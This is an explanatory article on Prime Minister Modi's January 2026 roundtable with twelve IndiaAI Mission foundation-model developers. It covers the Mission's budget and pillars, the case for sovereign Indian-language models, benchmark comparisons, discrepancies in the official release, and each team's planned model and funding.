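# Modi's January 2026 roundtable with twelve Indian AI startups

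## What was India preparing in January 2026?

On January 8, 2026, Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi held a roundtable at his New Delhi residence with twelve Indian organisations that were building AI models under a government programme. He asked them to make their models ethical, unbiased, transparent and based on data privacy principles, and promised full government support, according to PMIndia, the website of the Prime Minister's Office.

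The roundtable was part of the run-up to the AI Impact Summit, an international conference that India hosted five weeks later. It was also connected to the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that Modi's cabinet had approved in March 2024. PMIndia wrote that the twelve startups had qualified under a pillar of the summit, but that pillar is part of the Mission.

### The summits before Delhi

The United Kingdom convened the first summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The summit's purpose, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Twenty-eight countries, including India, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration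 warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models and names cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, governments named safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. India did not, but it joined the ministerial statement a day later, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers wrote about helping developing countries build AI capacity and reflecting linguistic diversity in AI. Modi took up both themes the following year.

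Modi co-chaired the third summit with French President Emmanuel Macron in Paris in February 2025. In his opening address, summarised by the Embassy of India, Paris, in *Prime Minister co-chairs AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that governance was about promoting innovation as well as managing risks, and that everyone should have access to AI, especially in the Global South (broadly, the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). He added that India, given its diversity, was building its own large language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. He also announced that India would host the next summit. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, as The Tribune reported in *Modi pitches for global efforts to ensure inclusive, sustainable AI*. The newspaper expected the Indian summit later in 2025, but the government scheduled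 it for February 16 to 20, 2026.

The Press Information Bureau (PIB), in *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), called the summit the first global AI summit in the Global South. That is true of the series that began at Bletchley, but the broader claim is shakier, since the Embassy of India, São Tomé, in *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2025), made it while also naming a Global AI Summit on Africa among the forerunners. The organisers arranged the programme under seven themes, including skills, science, economic growth, access to computing power, and safety, which had been the whole subject at Bletchley.

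### The IndiaAI Mission

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) set the overall policy direction for the summit and organised its exhibition. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission through its IndiaAI division. The cabinet approved the Mission on March 7, 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore, as PMIndia announced in *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*.

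Indian officials count in lakh and crore. A lakh is one hundred thousand, so the government's count of 1.8 lakh startups in India means 180,000. A crore is ten million, so the Mission's budget is about ₹104 billion. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the budget at $1.2 billion, or roughly $240 million a year over five years for everything the Mission does.

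The money goes to seven pillars. The table shows their status shortly before the roundtable, according to PIB's *Transforming India with AI* (2025), a government backgrounder dated December 30.

| Pillar | What it offers | State in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | AI chips for hire at a subsidised price | Over 38,000 chips, against a first target of 10,000 |
| Foundation Models | Support for teams building models in India | Twelve teams, from over 500 proposals |
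| AIKosh | A public platform for datasets and models | Over 5,500 datasets and 251 models |
| Application Development | AI tools for farming, health and other public needs | 30 approved applications by July |
| FutureSkills | Fellowships and teaching laboratories | Over 200 student fellowships by July; 31 laboratories |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI startups | A scheme to help ten startups expand into Europe |
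| Safe and Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible AI | 13 projects, on bias and privacy among other subjects |

Compute alone accounts for ₹4,563.36 crore, or 44% of the budget, according to a white paper on Indian models that Animesh Jain and Kunal Thakur wrote for the office of the government's Principal Scientific Adviser. The compute comes from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that developers use both to train AI models and to run them. Suppliers charge by the GPU hour, which is one hour of work by one chip. Training a model on 1,000 GPUs for 30 days takes 720,000 (7.2 lakh) GPU hours. That costs ₹4.68 crore at the Mission's subsidised rate of ₹65 an hour. It would cost ₹10.8 crore at ₹150 an hour, the average that suppliers bid for high-end chips in January 2025 (Aryan, 2025, *India's foundation artificial intelligence model in 8-10 months*).

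### What the government meant by a sovereign model

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. A company might train one multilingual language model, which a bank then adapts to answer customers and a school adapts to tutor pupils. Neither has to train a model from scratch. But Jain and Thakur point out that any bias in the underlying model can carry over into every product that relies on it.

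Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, the numbers it learns in training. The count is only a rough guide to ability. *IndicParam* (Maheshwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on the same exam questions in Indian languages. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, averaged 37.3%. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion and uses 17 billion at a time, averaged 35.5%.

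A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek does. When people worried in January 2025 that DeepSeek was sending user data to China, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, replied that the model would run on Indian servers, Aryan reported. Open weights make that possible because anyone with the parameters can run the model on their own machines. They do not by themselves disclose the training data, so an Indian engineer could run DeepSeek's model without learning what text it was trained on.

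"Sovereign model" is the government's term for a model built and controlled in India. The language models that Sarvam, a Bengaluru company, won approval in April 2025 to develop would qualify, but a copy of DeepSeek's model on an Indian server would not, because a Chinese company built it. The term doesn't cover the hardware a model runs on. Aryan lists the main chips that the Mission's suppliers offered in January 2025, all designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD. Vaishnaw said that India was working on its own GPU.

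### Why it wanted Indian models

Officials based part of their argument on language. The Eighth Schedule of India's constitution recognises 22 "scheduled languages". OpenAI noted in *Introducing IndQA* (2025) that about a billion Indians do not use English as their primary language, yet India is ChatGPT's second-largest market. Many Indians were already using foreign models, and the complaint was about how well those models served them.

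Language models are trained on text, much of it from the web, which has very little text in some Indian languages. Maheshwari and colleagues counted the words in FineWeb2, a large public collection of web text for training models. Marathi has 99.1 million speakers and 1,541 million words in FineWeb2, or about 16 words per speaker. Santali, another scheduled language, has 7.7 million speakers and 0.8 million words, or about one word for every ten speakers, so Marathi has about 150 times as much text per speaker.

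The models' scores were low as well. Maheshwari and colleagues tested models on 13,207 questions in eleven Indian languages from a national exam for would-be university teachers. Google's Gemini 2.5 did best with 58%, and OpenAI's GPT-5 came second with 45%. No model got above 53% in Santali or in Bodo, a language with a similarly small share of web text. These figures should be read with caution because the exam is hard, most of the questions test knowledge more than language, and there was no English version for comparison. BharatGen, one of the twelve startups, was also involved in the study.

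*HinTel-AlignBench* (2025) tested models on matching questions about images in English and Hindi. The models scored an average of 8.3 points lower in Hindi, though they did better in Hindi on one of the five tasks. In a smaller comparison that included Telugu, scores dropped by a similar amount in both Indian languages. So there was a real gap when Modi met the twelve startups, but for a language as large as Hindi it was moderate.

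Tests from later in 2026 give some reason to doubt that a model built in India would close the gap. *IndicDBBench* (2026) measures how well models turn ordinary questions into database queries. Sarvam's largest model, which the company trained for Indian languages, scored 7.0 points lower across five of them than in English, compared with a gap of 6.5 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (Jain, Mahajan and colleagues, August 2026) compared a 30-billion-parameter Sarvam model with Google's Gemma 4, an open-weight model of almost the same size, on facts about India. Gemma 4 scored higher in every Indian language tested. It answered 68.4% of Hindi history questions correctly, against 39.8% for Sarvam's model. Overall, Gemma 4 did better in Hindi than in English.

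Two tests cannot settle the matter, and neither covers speech, which several of the twelve startups work on. But they suggest that language is a better argument for collecting more Indian-language text than for Indian ownership of the model.

The case for India owning its AI models rests mainly on reducing its dependence on foreign developers, and has little to do with benchmark scores. The cabinet had made "tech sovereignty" an aim of the Mission in 2024. On January 27, 2025, Abhishek Singh, the MeitY official who headed IndiaAI, complained that the core models in use, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, were all foreign, as StartupTalky reported in *MeitY Requests Ideas for Developing India's Own AI Foundation Paradigm*. Jain and Thakur argue that relying on foreign models limits India's ability to ensure transparency, inclusion and a fit with national priorities. For instance, a ministry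 that rents a foreign model cannot inspect the training data or decide which language the developer improves next. Open weights reduce this dependence in part, since nobody can withdraw a model that India has already downloaded, but the foreign developer still chooses the training data.

There was also a cultural argument. Ramakrishnan of BharatGen told Shaastra, a magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, that sovereign AI should reflect India's own philosophical traditions and social realities. On this view, models that learn mostly from Western web text absorb Western assumptions about individuals, families and what counts as a correct answer. This is plausible but much harder to measure than a gap in exam scores, and training a model in India would not remove those assumptions if most of the text still came from the same web.

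### The call for proposals

IndiaAI published its call for proposals for foundation models on January 30, 2025. According to *Information Webinar on Call for Proposals for India's Foundation AI Models*, startups, researchers and entrepreneurs could propose large or small models, for text alone or for several kinds of data, as long as they used Indian datasets for training.

Ten days earlier DeepSeek had released R1, a model that drew worldwide attention because the company said it had spent far less than its American rivals. The call was probably in part a reaction to R1. Vaishnaw brought up DeepSeek himself that day, telling reporters that the company had trained its model on 2,000 GPUs, while India had just lined up 18,693. But the cabinet had included Indian foundation models in the Mission almost eleven months before the call, and Vaishnaw said that MeitY had been working on a framework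 with experts for 18 months. R1 added an example of a cheap model that could compete, which mattered to a programme with $1.2 billion to spread over seven pillars.

The call drew 506 proposals by the end of April 2025, IndiaAI reported in *Building India's Foundational AI Models*, and the government chose the twelve startups from them in two rounds. Vaishnaw believed that at least six developers could produce foundation models within four to six months on an optimistic estimate, and within eight to ten months at most. Ten months after the call was November 30, 2025. The summit, where the government planned to show off India's AI capabilities, was due to open eleven weeks later, and Modi called the developers to his residence about halfway between the two dates.

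## What happened at the meeting?

Modi met the startups behind closed doors. Public information about the meeting comes from a press release by the Prime Minister's Office, two posts Modi wrote on X that day, and later interviews with attendees. The release is the fullest source and the only one that contains all four principles.

### The official account

Modi chaired the roundtable at his official residence, 7, Lok Kalyan Marg. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, and Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, also attended. PMIndia's release lists the twelve startups as Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket AI, Gnani, Gan, Avataar, Genloop, Fractal, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Zenteiq and Tech Mahindra, although Tech Mahindra is a large IT services company.

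The twelve startups presented their work to Modi. Much of it concerned language, including models for Indian languages and tools that turn speech into text or text into audio and video. Other projects involved 3D content for online shopping and marketing, engineering simulations, materials research, data analysis, and medical diagnosis and research.

The release attributes the remarks to the startups as a group. They praised India's commitment to AI and said that the country now had a good environment for developing it. They also said that the centre of AI innovation and deployment was beginning to shift towards India. That was generous to India, since models from Google and OpenAI had done best when Maheshwari and colleagues tested models on exams in Indian languages.

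Modi called startups and AI entrepreneurs "co-architects of India's future". He said that India could both innovate and use innovations on a large scale, and that it should offer the world a distinctive AI model in the spirit of "Made in India, Made for the World". He described the world's trust in India as the country's biggest strength. The next sentence of the release reports his request for ethical, unbiased and transparent models based on data privacy principles. This placement suggests that Modi saw the four principles partly as a way to win users abroad.

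He then urged the startups to aim for global leadership from India. In his view, India could promote affordable and inclusive AI around the world, as well as "frugal innovation" (making useful products cheaply). He also suggested that Indian models should promote local content and regional languages.

According to the release, Modi assured the startups of "full government support for the success of their AI models". This promise appears only in one line of the highlights above the main text. The release does not specify a sum of money, number of chips or period of time, and it does not make the support conditional on the four principles.

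Modi's posts on X are shorter and have a different emphasis. In the first, which IANS's *PM Modi urges startups to leverage AI for societal good* (2026) quotes at length, he praised "youngsters" from the startup world for their work in e-commerce, marketing, engineering simulations, materials research and healthcare. He did not name language models, though his "and more" may include them. In the second, he wrote that he had stressed making AI "affordable, inclusive and transparent". Transparency is the only one of the four principles in his posts, and the wording of the other three comes from his office's summary of what he said.

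The second post also mentions support, but for a far larger group than the twelve startups. Modi wrote that he had "reiterated" his government's support for "all those working on AI".

### Two versions of the release

Two official copies of the release have different headlines. According to the PMIndia headline, the startups had qualified under the "Foundation Model Pillar", and AI's centre of gravity "is beginning to shift" towards India. According to the headline on Modi's personal website, narendramodi.in, they had qualified for the "AI for ALL: Global Impact Challenge", and the centre of gravity "is shifting" (*PM Modi chairs Roundtable with Indian AI Start-Ups*, 2026). The main text of both copies mentions the pillar and uses "is beginning to shift", so the headline on Modi's website contradicts the text below it.

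S. Krishnan, the secretary of MeitY and its most senior civil servant, said on January 12 that the government had selected the twelve startups under the IndiaAI Mission to build foundation models, according to ANI's *Prime Minister greatly encouraged them, explained India's AI vision* (2026). That selection was separate from AI for ALL, an international competition that MeitY organised for the summit. AI for ALL drew more than 1,350 applications from over 60 countries, and the organisers announced its 20 finalists on February 15, more than five weeks after the roundtable, as NDTV (2026) reported.

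Most of the early press reports named the competition. Business Today's *PM Modi calls AI startups ‘co-architects of India’s future’ at high-powered roundtable* (2026) did so at 3:49 pm on the day of the meeting, and Republic World's *PM Modi Chairs Roundtable With Indian AI Startups* (2026) did so at 4:24 pm. The Tribune's *PM Modi chairs Roundtable with Indian AI start-ups* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI, also named it. But FinTech BizNews' *12 Indian AI Start-ups Present Their Work To PM* (2026), also dated January 8, named the pillar instead, so both versions appeared that day.

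The Prime Minister's Office probably named the competition throughout at first, then corrected the text but left the old headline on Modi's website. This inference rests mainly on reports by Republic World and ANI. Both followed the main text of the release almost word for word, but named the competition exactly where the official copies now have the pillar, and attributed that description to the Prime Minister's Office. The times do not prove the order. The copy on Modi's website is stamped 14:48, but someone may have edited the text later, and neither PMIndia nor FinTech BizNews gives a time.

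The change from "is shifting" to "is beginning to shift" is less significant than it looks, because the more cautious wording was probably in the main text from the start and "is shifting" was a shortened headline. Republic World and ANI used "is beginning to shift" in the same reports that named the competition.

ANI was still repeating the wrong description days later, on January 13, in the same report that quoted Krishnan's correct one. The difference affects how one reads Modi's promise of full government support. The twelve startups already belonged to a government programme set up to support them, so they already had or expected at least part of what he promised. For entrants in a competition, that support would have been new.

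### What the attendees said

Storyboard18's *PM Modi holds closed-door AI review with IndiaAI startups* (2026) reports what attendees told the news site Moneycontrol about the format. The meeting lasted more than ninety minutes. Each company gave a short presentation, and then there was an open discussion. Ninety minutes allows only seven and a half per company, even without the discussion, so Modi can't have gone into much technical detail with each team. The participants said he wanted to know who the companies were, how they were developing their models and how the Mission was progressing. Krishnan also attended, though the official release does not list him.

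According to the same participants, Modi warned against building "AI toys", meaning products that are convenient but have no lasting impact. He wanted technology that could work across India's languages and regions. He also worried that people find it increasingly hard to tell whether content is authentic. The group discussed watermarking, which adds a signal to AI-generated text or images so that others can identify them later. The government had proposed new rules on AI-generated content in late 2025, partly to curb deepfakes.

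In an Economic Times report reposted by Infinity Compliance, founders recalled Modi directing them to prioritise trust, transparency and watermarking, but Storyboard18 presented watermarking as one idea among several. Neither the official release nor Modi's posts mention watermarking, and without a transcript there is no way to tell whether it was an instruction or a suggestion.

The Economic Times also reported that Modi told the founders to put their "best foot forward" at the February summit, with product demonstrations and launches. Storyboard18 wrote that nobody announced specific deadlines, but the government expected to see results at the summit. The summit seems to have been the deadline in practice. Ganesh Gopalan, co-founder of Gnani, said his company aimed to have the first version of a voice-to-voice model ready by then.

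The founders told Modi that global companies benefit from having their AI built into platforms and devices that people already use. Indian developers also need wide adoption, because it helps them improve their models. The founders wanted help reaching users, which computing power alone would not provide. None of the participants' accounts includes a reply from Modi.

The interviews attendees gave under their own names contain a lot of praise but only a little information. The Tribune's *AI startups praise ethical, India-centric vision after roundtable with PM Modi* (2026), another ANI report, quotes twelve people. Eleven came from organisations on the official list. The twelfth was Siddharth Panwar, chief executive of NeuroDX, which is not on the list. NeuroDX is probably another name for Intellihealth, the only listed organisation the report does not quote.

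A few of the twelve did describe what Modi had talked about:

- Ayush Gupta of Genloop said that Modi gave them a "formula", which was that India's AI has to be authentic and ethical.
- Hrishikesh Bal of BharatGen said that Modi was thinking beyond chatbots, about the role of AI in science and innovation.
- Srikanth Velamakanni of Fractal described Modi's vision as Indian models, trained on Indian data and available to every citizen in their own language.
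- Panwar came away thinking that Indian developers did not have to copy the West.
- Nikhil Malhotra of Tech Mahindra recalled a story that Modi had told in France about painters, most of whom paint with their right hand.

Malhotra did not explain the last example, but it was probably about bias. An image generator trained on pictures of mostly right-handed people tends to draw people as right-handed, even when a user asks for someone left-handed.

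Parth Sarthi, a research engineer at Gan, said that he had moved back from the United States because of Modi's vision and the IndiaAI Mission, and that India now had the GPUs and funding to build competitive models. One engineer's move is weak evidence for ANI's suggestion that India is reversing its brain drain.

These quotations are a better guide to the gist of the meeting than to Modi's exact words. IANS's *PM Modi inspires us to create AI that can transform people’s lives* (2026) also quotes Gupta, but in that version Modi wanted AI that was "trustworthy" and followed ethical principles, and the word "authentic" does not appear. The agencies may have translated the same remarks from Hindi differently. The speakers also had an obvious reason to be polite, because the government had selected all their organisations for support.

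The table shows which points each kind of source attributes to Modi.

| Point | Official release | Modi's posts on X | Attendees' accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical models | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unbiased models | Yes | No | Possibly, in the story about painters |
| Transparent models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data privacy | Yes | No | No |
| Affordable AI | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI in Indian languages | Yes | No | Yes |
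| Watermarking | No | No | Yes |
| Demonstrations at the summit | No | No | Yes |
| Government support for the startups | Yes | Yes | No explicit promise |

Data privacy appears only in a brief phrase in the official release. None of the attendees described Modi discussing it, but most of them gave reporters only a sentence or two, so he may well have raised it. They said more about the summit, where several of them planned to show products within weeks.

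### Gaps in the record

The Prime Minister's Office does not appear to have published a transcript, minutes or the startups' presentations. The release does not define any of the four principles or name anyone who would check whether models met them. Krishnan did not define them either when he spoke to ANI four days later. He described the aim as responsible, ethical AI "rooted in Indian values", a phrase that is not in the release.

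The accounts also contain no sign of disagreement. The closest thing to a complaint is the founders' point about distribution, which reached the public through unnamed participants. Twelve organisations with very different products could easily have had different views on, say, watermarking or how much of their training data to disclose, but the accounts are not detailed enough to show whether they did.

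The release reports Modi's request and his promise, but not whether any of the twelve startups accepted the four principles, agreed to a date or committed to releasing a particular model.

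## Who were the twelve, and what had they promised?

The twelve organisations had won a government competition that ran from January to September 2025 and drew 506 proposals. The winners ranged from small companies planning models of a few billion parameters to a group of universities planning one with a trillion.

### How the government chose them

Vaishnaw opened the competition on January 30, 2025, and MeitY published the selection criteria that day in *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Reviewers would assess the team's expertise, technical approach, data plans and timetable. They would also consider whether the model would be useful to society, whether the budget made sense and whether the project could eventually support itself. Applicants had to comply with India's data protection and IT laws and have a strategy for reducing bias.

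The twelve had faced questions about ethics, bias and privacy almost a year before Modi raised them at the roundtable. Transparency was the only principle missing from MeitY's list.

The newspaper Janmabhumi published more of the call's wording. Reviewers would consider a team's "prior experience in building models". Developers would keep the intellectual property in their models, and in return the government would get a perpetual licence to use them for public purposes.

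MeitY accepted proposals on a rolling basis and evaluated them first come, first served. The first deadline was February 15, 16 days after the call, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Will Have Full Autonomy To Use Models Backed By IndiaAI Mission*. The first phase drew 67 proposals and the second another 120, according to Inc42's *Govt To ‘Pause’ Proposals For Building AI Foundational Models Post April 22*. IndiaAI eventually extended the third deadline to April 30. It counted 506 proposals in total, so 319 of them, or 63%, arrived in the third phase.

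Officials told Rediff how the review would work (*50+ Firms Join Race For India AI*, 2025). Applicants would submit a proof of concept (evidence that an idea can work), and a technical committee would shortlist companies, which would then start work on prototypes.

The government announced the winners on three dates:

- On April 26, 2025, it chose Sarvam from the 67 first-phase applicants, according to siliconindia's *Sarvam AI Selected to Build India's First Homegrown LLM*. The call was still open for another four days, so most of the 506 proposals never competed with Sarvam's.
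- On May 30, it added Soket, Gnani and Gan, as Rediff Money reported in *India Selects 3 AI Teams for Foundation Models* (2025).
- On September 18, Vaishnaw named the other eight at an event to promote the AI Impact Summit.

### What each had undertaken to build

The table combines the government's announcements with press reports. The main source for the September round is Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* (2025), which gives funding for only three of the eight winners. A dash means that none of these sources gives the figure.

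| Organisation | Chosen in 2025 | Planned model | Parameters | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | April | Language models with reasoning and voice | 70 billion, later 120 billion | ₹246.72 crore |
| Soket AI | May | Open-source model for Indian languages | 120 billion | – |
| Gnani | May | Real-time voice model | 14 billion | – |
| Gan | May | Multilingual model for generating speech | 70 billion | – |
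| BharatGen | September | Models for text, speech and images | 2 billion to 1 trillion | ₹988.6 crore |
| Tech Mahindra | September | Model for Hindi dialects and other Indian languages | 8 billion | ₹1.06 crore |
| Avataar | September | Models for farming, health and government | Up to 70 billion | – |
| Zenteiq | September | Science and engineering model | – | ₹75 crore in the first year |
| Shodh AI | September | Model for discovering materials | 7 billion | – |
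| Intellihealth | September | Model for analysing brain signals | 20 billion | – |
| Fractal | September | Reasoning models, some for medicine | 2 billion to 70 billion | ₹34.58 crore |
| Genloop | September | Three small language models | 2 billion each | – |

Several of the sizes are upper limits, so BharatGen could release a 2-billion-parameter model and be within its range, though the model would be far smaller than what the government had advertised. The announcements also cover size in much more detail than quality. They set no minimum test scores, so a team could build a model of the promised size that performed badly.

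### Indian-language and speech models

Half of the twelve worked mainly on Indian languages. Sarvam, co-founded by Vivek Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar, had the earliest start, and its users already included UIDAI, the agency behind India's biometric identity system. In *The government of India selects Sarvam* (2025), Sarvam AI promised to train its model from scratch in India. The three versions it named were Sarvam-Large for advanced reasoning, Sarvam-Small for real-time conversation, and Sarvam-Edge for running on devices such as phones. The company planned to work with AI4Bharat, a language research group at IIT Madras.

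Sarvam was also the only one of the twelve with a well-publicised deadline. Raghavan said the company had asked for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI Will Build India’s First Indigenous AI Foundational model*. Six months from the selection was late October 2025, but Sarvam still had not released the model when it met Modi in January. By then the government had a later date in mind, since Vaishnaw had said in September that the first four teams were on track to unveil their models by the summit.

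The government put its support for Sarvam at ₹246.72 crore in PIB's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026), almost exactly the price of the computing. Sarvam was to have 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Suppliers' lowest bid for a six-month rental was ₹139 an hour per chip, which comes to ₹246 crore over 180 days. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gave a subsidy of only ₹98.68 crore, or 40% of the cost, but also reported that the government would cover the full cost for foundation models.

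BharatGen received four times as much as Sarvam. It is a non-profit consortium based at IIT Bombay and had formally launched only ten months before its selection (Das, 2025, *BharatGen is highest-funded AI entity with $112-mn grant*). IIT Bombay professor Ganesh Ramakrishnan is its principal investigator. Its nine members include six Indian Institutes of Technology and a management school (Agarwal, 2025, *IndiaAI Mission grants Rs 1,500 cr boost*).

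BharatGen's largest planned model would have a trillion parameters, about 345 times as many as its existing language model, Param-1, which had 2.9 billion. BharatGen told Agarwal that it would spend less than a quarter of its money on staff, data and overheads. That leaves at least ₹741 crore for computing, three times Sarvam's entire allocation.

It also had to add languages. PIB wrote in December 2025 that BharatGen's AI supported 22 Indian languages. But Param-1 had been trained on English and Hindi text, and Agarwal had reported in September that covering all 22 scheduled languages was the next phase. PIB may have been describing the goal, or counting tools other than the language model.

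Soket planned a model with 120 billion parameters for defence, healthcare and education. It was the largest model planned by the first four teams until Sarvam's plan grew to the same size. Soket was still far short of that target later in 2026, when it released a model with 26 billion parameters, according to Telecompaper's *India's Soket AI raises USD 27 million to develop AI foundation models*.

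Both Soket and BharatGen promised open-source models. Developers often call a model open-source when only its weights are public, and the announcements did not make clear whether either team would also publish its training data.

Gnani and Gan both worked on speech. Many voice assistants chain three models. The first turns the user's speech into text, the second writes a reply, and the third reads it aloud. Each step adds delay, and the written transcript loses the speaker's tone. Gnani wanted a single system that could process speech and reason about it in real time. Gan worked on the last step and aimed for "superhuman" text-to-speech that would surpass the world's leading systems.

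Ganesh Gopalan, Gnani's founder and chief executive, told Inc42 for *Inside India's High-Stakes Bet To Build Its Own GPT* that he was confident of getting computing power but did not want to get his hopes up about other help. Entrepreneur India reported that by mid-September, Gnani and Sarvam were the only selected companies with subsidised GPUs. Soket and Gan were still waiting almost four months after their selection, which makes it harder to blame them for having little to show by January.

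Gan has probably changed its name to Chariot Artificial Intelligence since the roundtable. Prokerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that MeitY launched Chariot's models in November 2026 and described the company as one of the first four teams selected. Of those four, Sarvam, Soket and Gnani kept their names, which leaves Gan. Chariot's models also generate speech.

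Tech Mahindra's project was much smaller. Its Maker's Lab unit was to build an 8-billion-parameter model for Hindi dialects and certain groups of Indian languages. The unit was also developing Orion, a platform for AI agents that could help deliver government services, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as finding the right form and filling it in. The ₹1.06 crore award would pay for about 100 H100 chips for a month at the lowest price bid in January 2025, so either the plan was modest or Tech Mahindra expected to pay for much of it itself.

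### Video and 3D content

Vaishnaw argued in September that models for particular sectors would be more effective and more in demand than large general ones, and that India would need "a thousand smaller models" as well as large ones. The remaining six teams' models mostly fit that description, although some were not especially small.

Avataar's plans are the hardest to establish because published descriptions differ. In September 2025, Entrepreneur India described its project as a set of models of up to 70 billion parameters for farming, healthcare and government. The models would work in Indian languages, and users would reach them through an "AI coach". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described a single 70-billion-parameter "avatar model" for the same sectors.

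PMIndia listed 3D content for online shopping and marketing among the work of the roundtable's participants without naming the company responsible, which was probably Avataar. By July 2026, the government was telling Parliament that Avataar was building a video generation model, according to Kotak Neo's *Government Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models Under IndiaAI Mission*. Language and video may be parts of one plan, since an avatar that coaches farmers would need both, or the company may have changed its plan. A video model alone would be a different product from the one announced in September.

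### Engineering, materials and health

Zenteiq began in 2022 as an experiment in using AI in higher education, then switched to tools for science and engineering, according to Startuppedia. Its founder, Sashikumaar Ganesan, is a professor at the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru. The company focuses on heat, which matters in the design of batteries, chips, aircraft and electric vehicles. Engineers usually simulate heat flow by dividing an object into many small pieces and calculating how heat moves between them. These simulations can be slow, and a trained model can sometimes estimate the result much faster. Zenteiq's planned foundation model, BrahmAI, would learn from scientific data.

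Shodh AI wanted to speed up the discovery of new materials for uses such as electronics and clean energy. Its 7-billion-parameter model would help researchers gather data, plan experiments and evaluate the results. Shodh depended on laboratories more than most of the twelve, because someone still has to make and test the promising materials a model suggests.

Intellihealth planned a model to analyse electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The model would help doctors screen for neurological disorders early, and could also support brain-computer interfaces, which let people control devices with brain signals. Entrepreneur India lists the company as "NeuroDX (Intellihealth)", so Siddharth Panwar, the NeuroDX chief executive who spoke to reporters after the roundtable, leads this company.

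Most of the twelve could train largely on text or speech, but Intellihealth needed recordings of people's brains, so data privacy was a particularly practical concern for it.

### Data analysis and reasoning

Fractal, a data analytics company, promised to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Srikanth Velamakanni, its co-founder and chief executive, promised models of 2 billion to 70 billion parameters, including some for medicine. He also promised a reasoning test based on India's hardest exams, such as the entrance exams for engineering and medical colleges. This was one of the few promises that included a way to measure the results, though Fractal would write the test used on its own models.

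Entrepreneur India called the project India's first large reasoning model. That is doubtful, because Sarvam had already released a 24-billion-parameter model with a reasoning mode in May 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East claimed only that the project would be the country's first domain-specific reasoning model.

Parameter counts are also a poor guide to the scale of a project. Fractal received ₹34.58 crore for models of up to 70 billion parameters, about a seventh of what Sarvam received after announcing a model of that size. Training costs depend on the amount of data as well as the number of parameters, and a company can add its own money.

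Genloop planned the smallest models, three with 2 billion parameters each, called Yukti Base, Varta Instruction and Kavach Guard. Judging by their names, they were a general model, a version that follows instructions, and a filter for unsafe content. All three were to support the 22 scheduled languages. Small models are cheaper to run and can fit on ordinary devices, but they usually contain less knowledge, and covering 22 languages with 2 billion parameters is ambitious. PMIndia's list of work at the roundtable also included data analysis for business decisions, which probably referred to Genloop, Fractal or both.

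### Were they all startups?

PMIndia and PIB called all twelve "start-ups". The word, in its ordinary sense of a young company trying to grow quickly, fits nine of them reasonably well, but not BharatGen, Tech Mahindra or Fractal.

BharatGen was young, but it was a non-profit run by academic institutions and funded mainly by the government. Tech Mahindra is a large listed company. PIB's list names only its Maker's Lab, which fits the description "startup" slightly better, since a small research unit can work much like one. But the lab has a large parent company to fall back on.

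Fractal was an established business preparing to sell shares to the public. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Data, AI, & Machine Learning* expected the sale to value "India's first artificial-intelligence unicorn" at over $3.5 billion. Some people would still call Fractal a startup, since a unicorn is a private startup worth at least $1 billion.

This should not have made the three ineligible, because IndiaAI had invited institutions and research organisations as well as startups. Abhishek Singh, who headed IndiaAI, had also said that companies and researchers could apply as a consortium. Officials made the mistake afterwards, when they described the winners, and their descriptions were inconsistent. PIB's February 2026 document on Sarvam refers to "12 organisations".

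Calling all twelve companies "startups" probably gives readers the wrong idea of how the government's money was distributed. Agarwal put the September round at ₹1,500 crore. If that covers all eight winners, BharatGen, Fractal and Tech Mahindra received 68% of it, and BharatGen alone received 66%. The other five, which fit the usual meaning of "startup", shared about ₹476 crore.

### Did the selection favour well-resourced teams?

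In *From Proposals to Products*, a review for the Indian think tank IMPRI, Sachdeva raised the concern that the process had favoured established startups and academic groups. Smaller organisations and researchers outside India's biggest cities might have struggled to compete. Sachdeva presented this as a possibility, because the government had not published data on applicants. Without that data, outsiders cannot tell whether small teams lost unfairly, submitted weaker proposals or rarely applied.

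The rules give some grounds for the concern. Crediting teams for past models helps those that already had access to expensive chips, and the programme was supposed to widen that access. Teams that already had a plan and staff were also better placed to meet a deadline 16 days after the call. Sarvam and BharatGen had both built language models before the government selected them.

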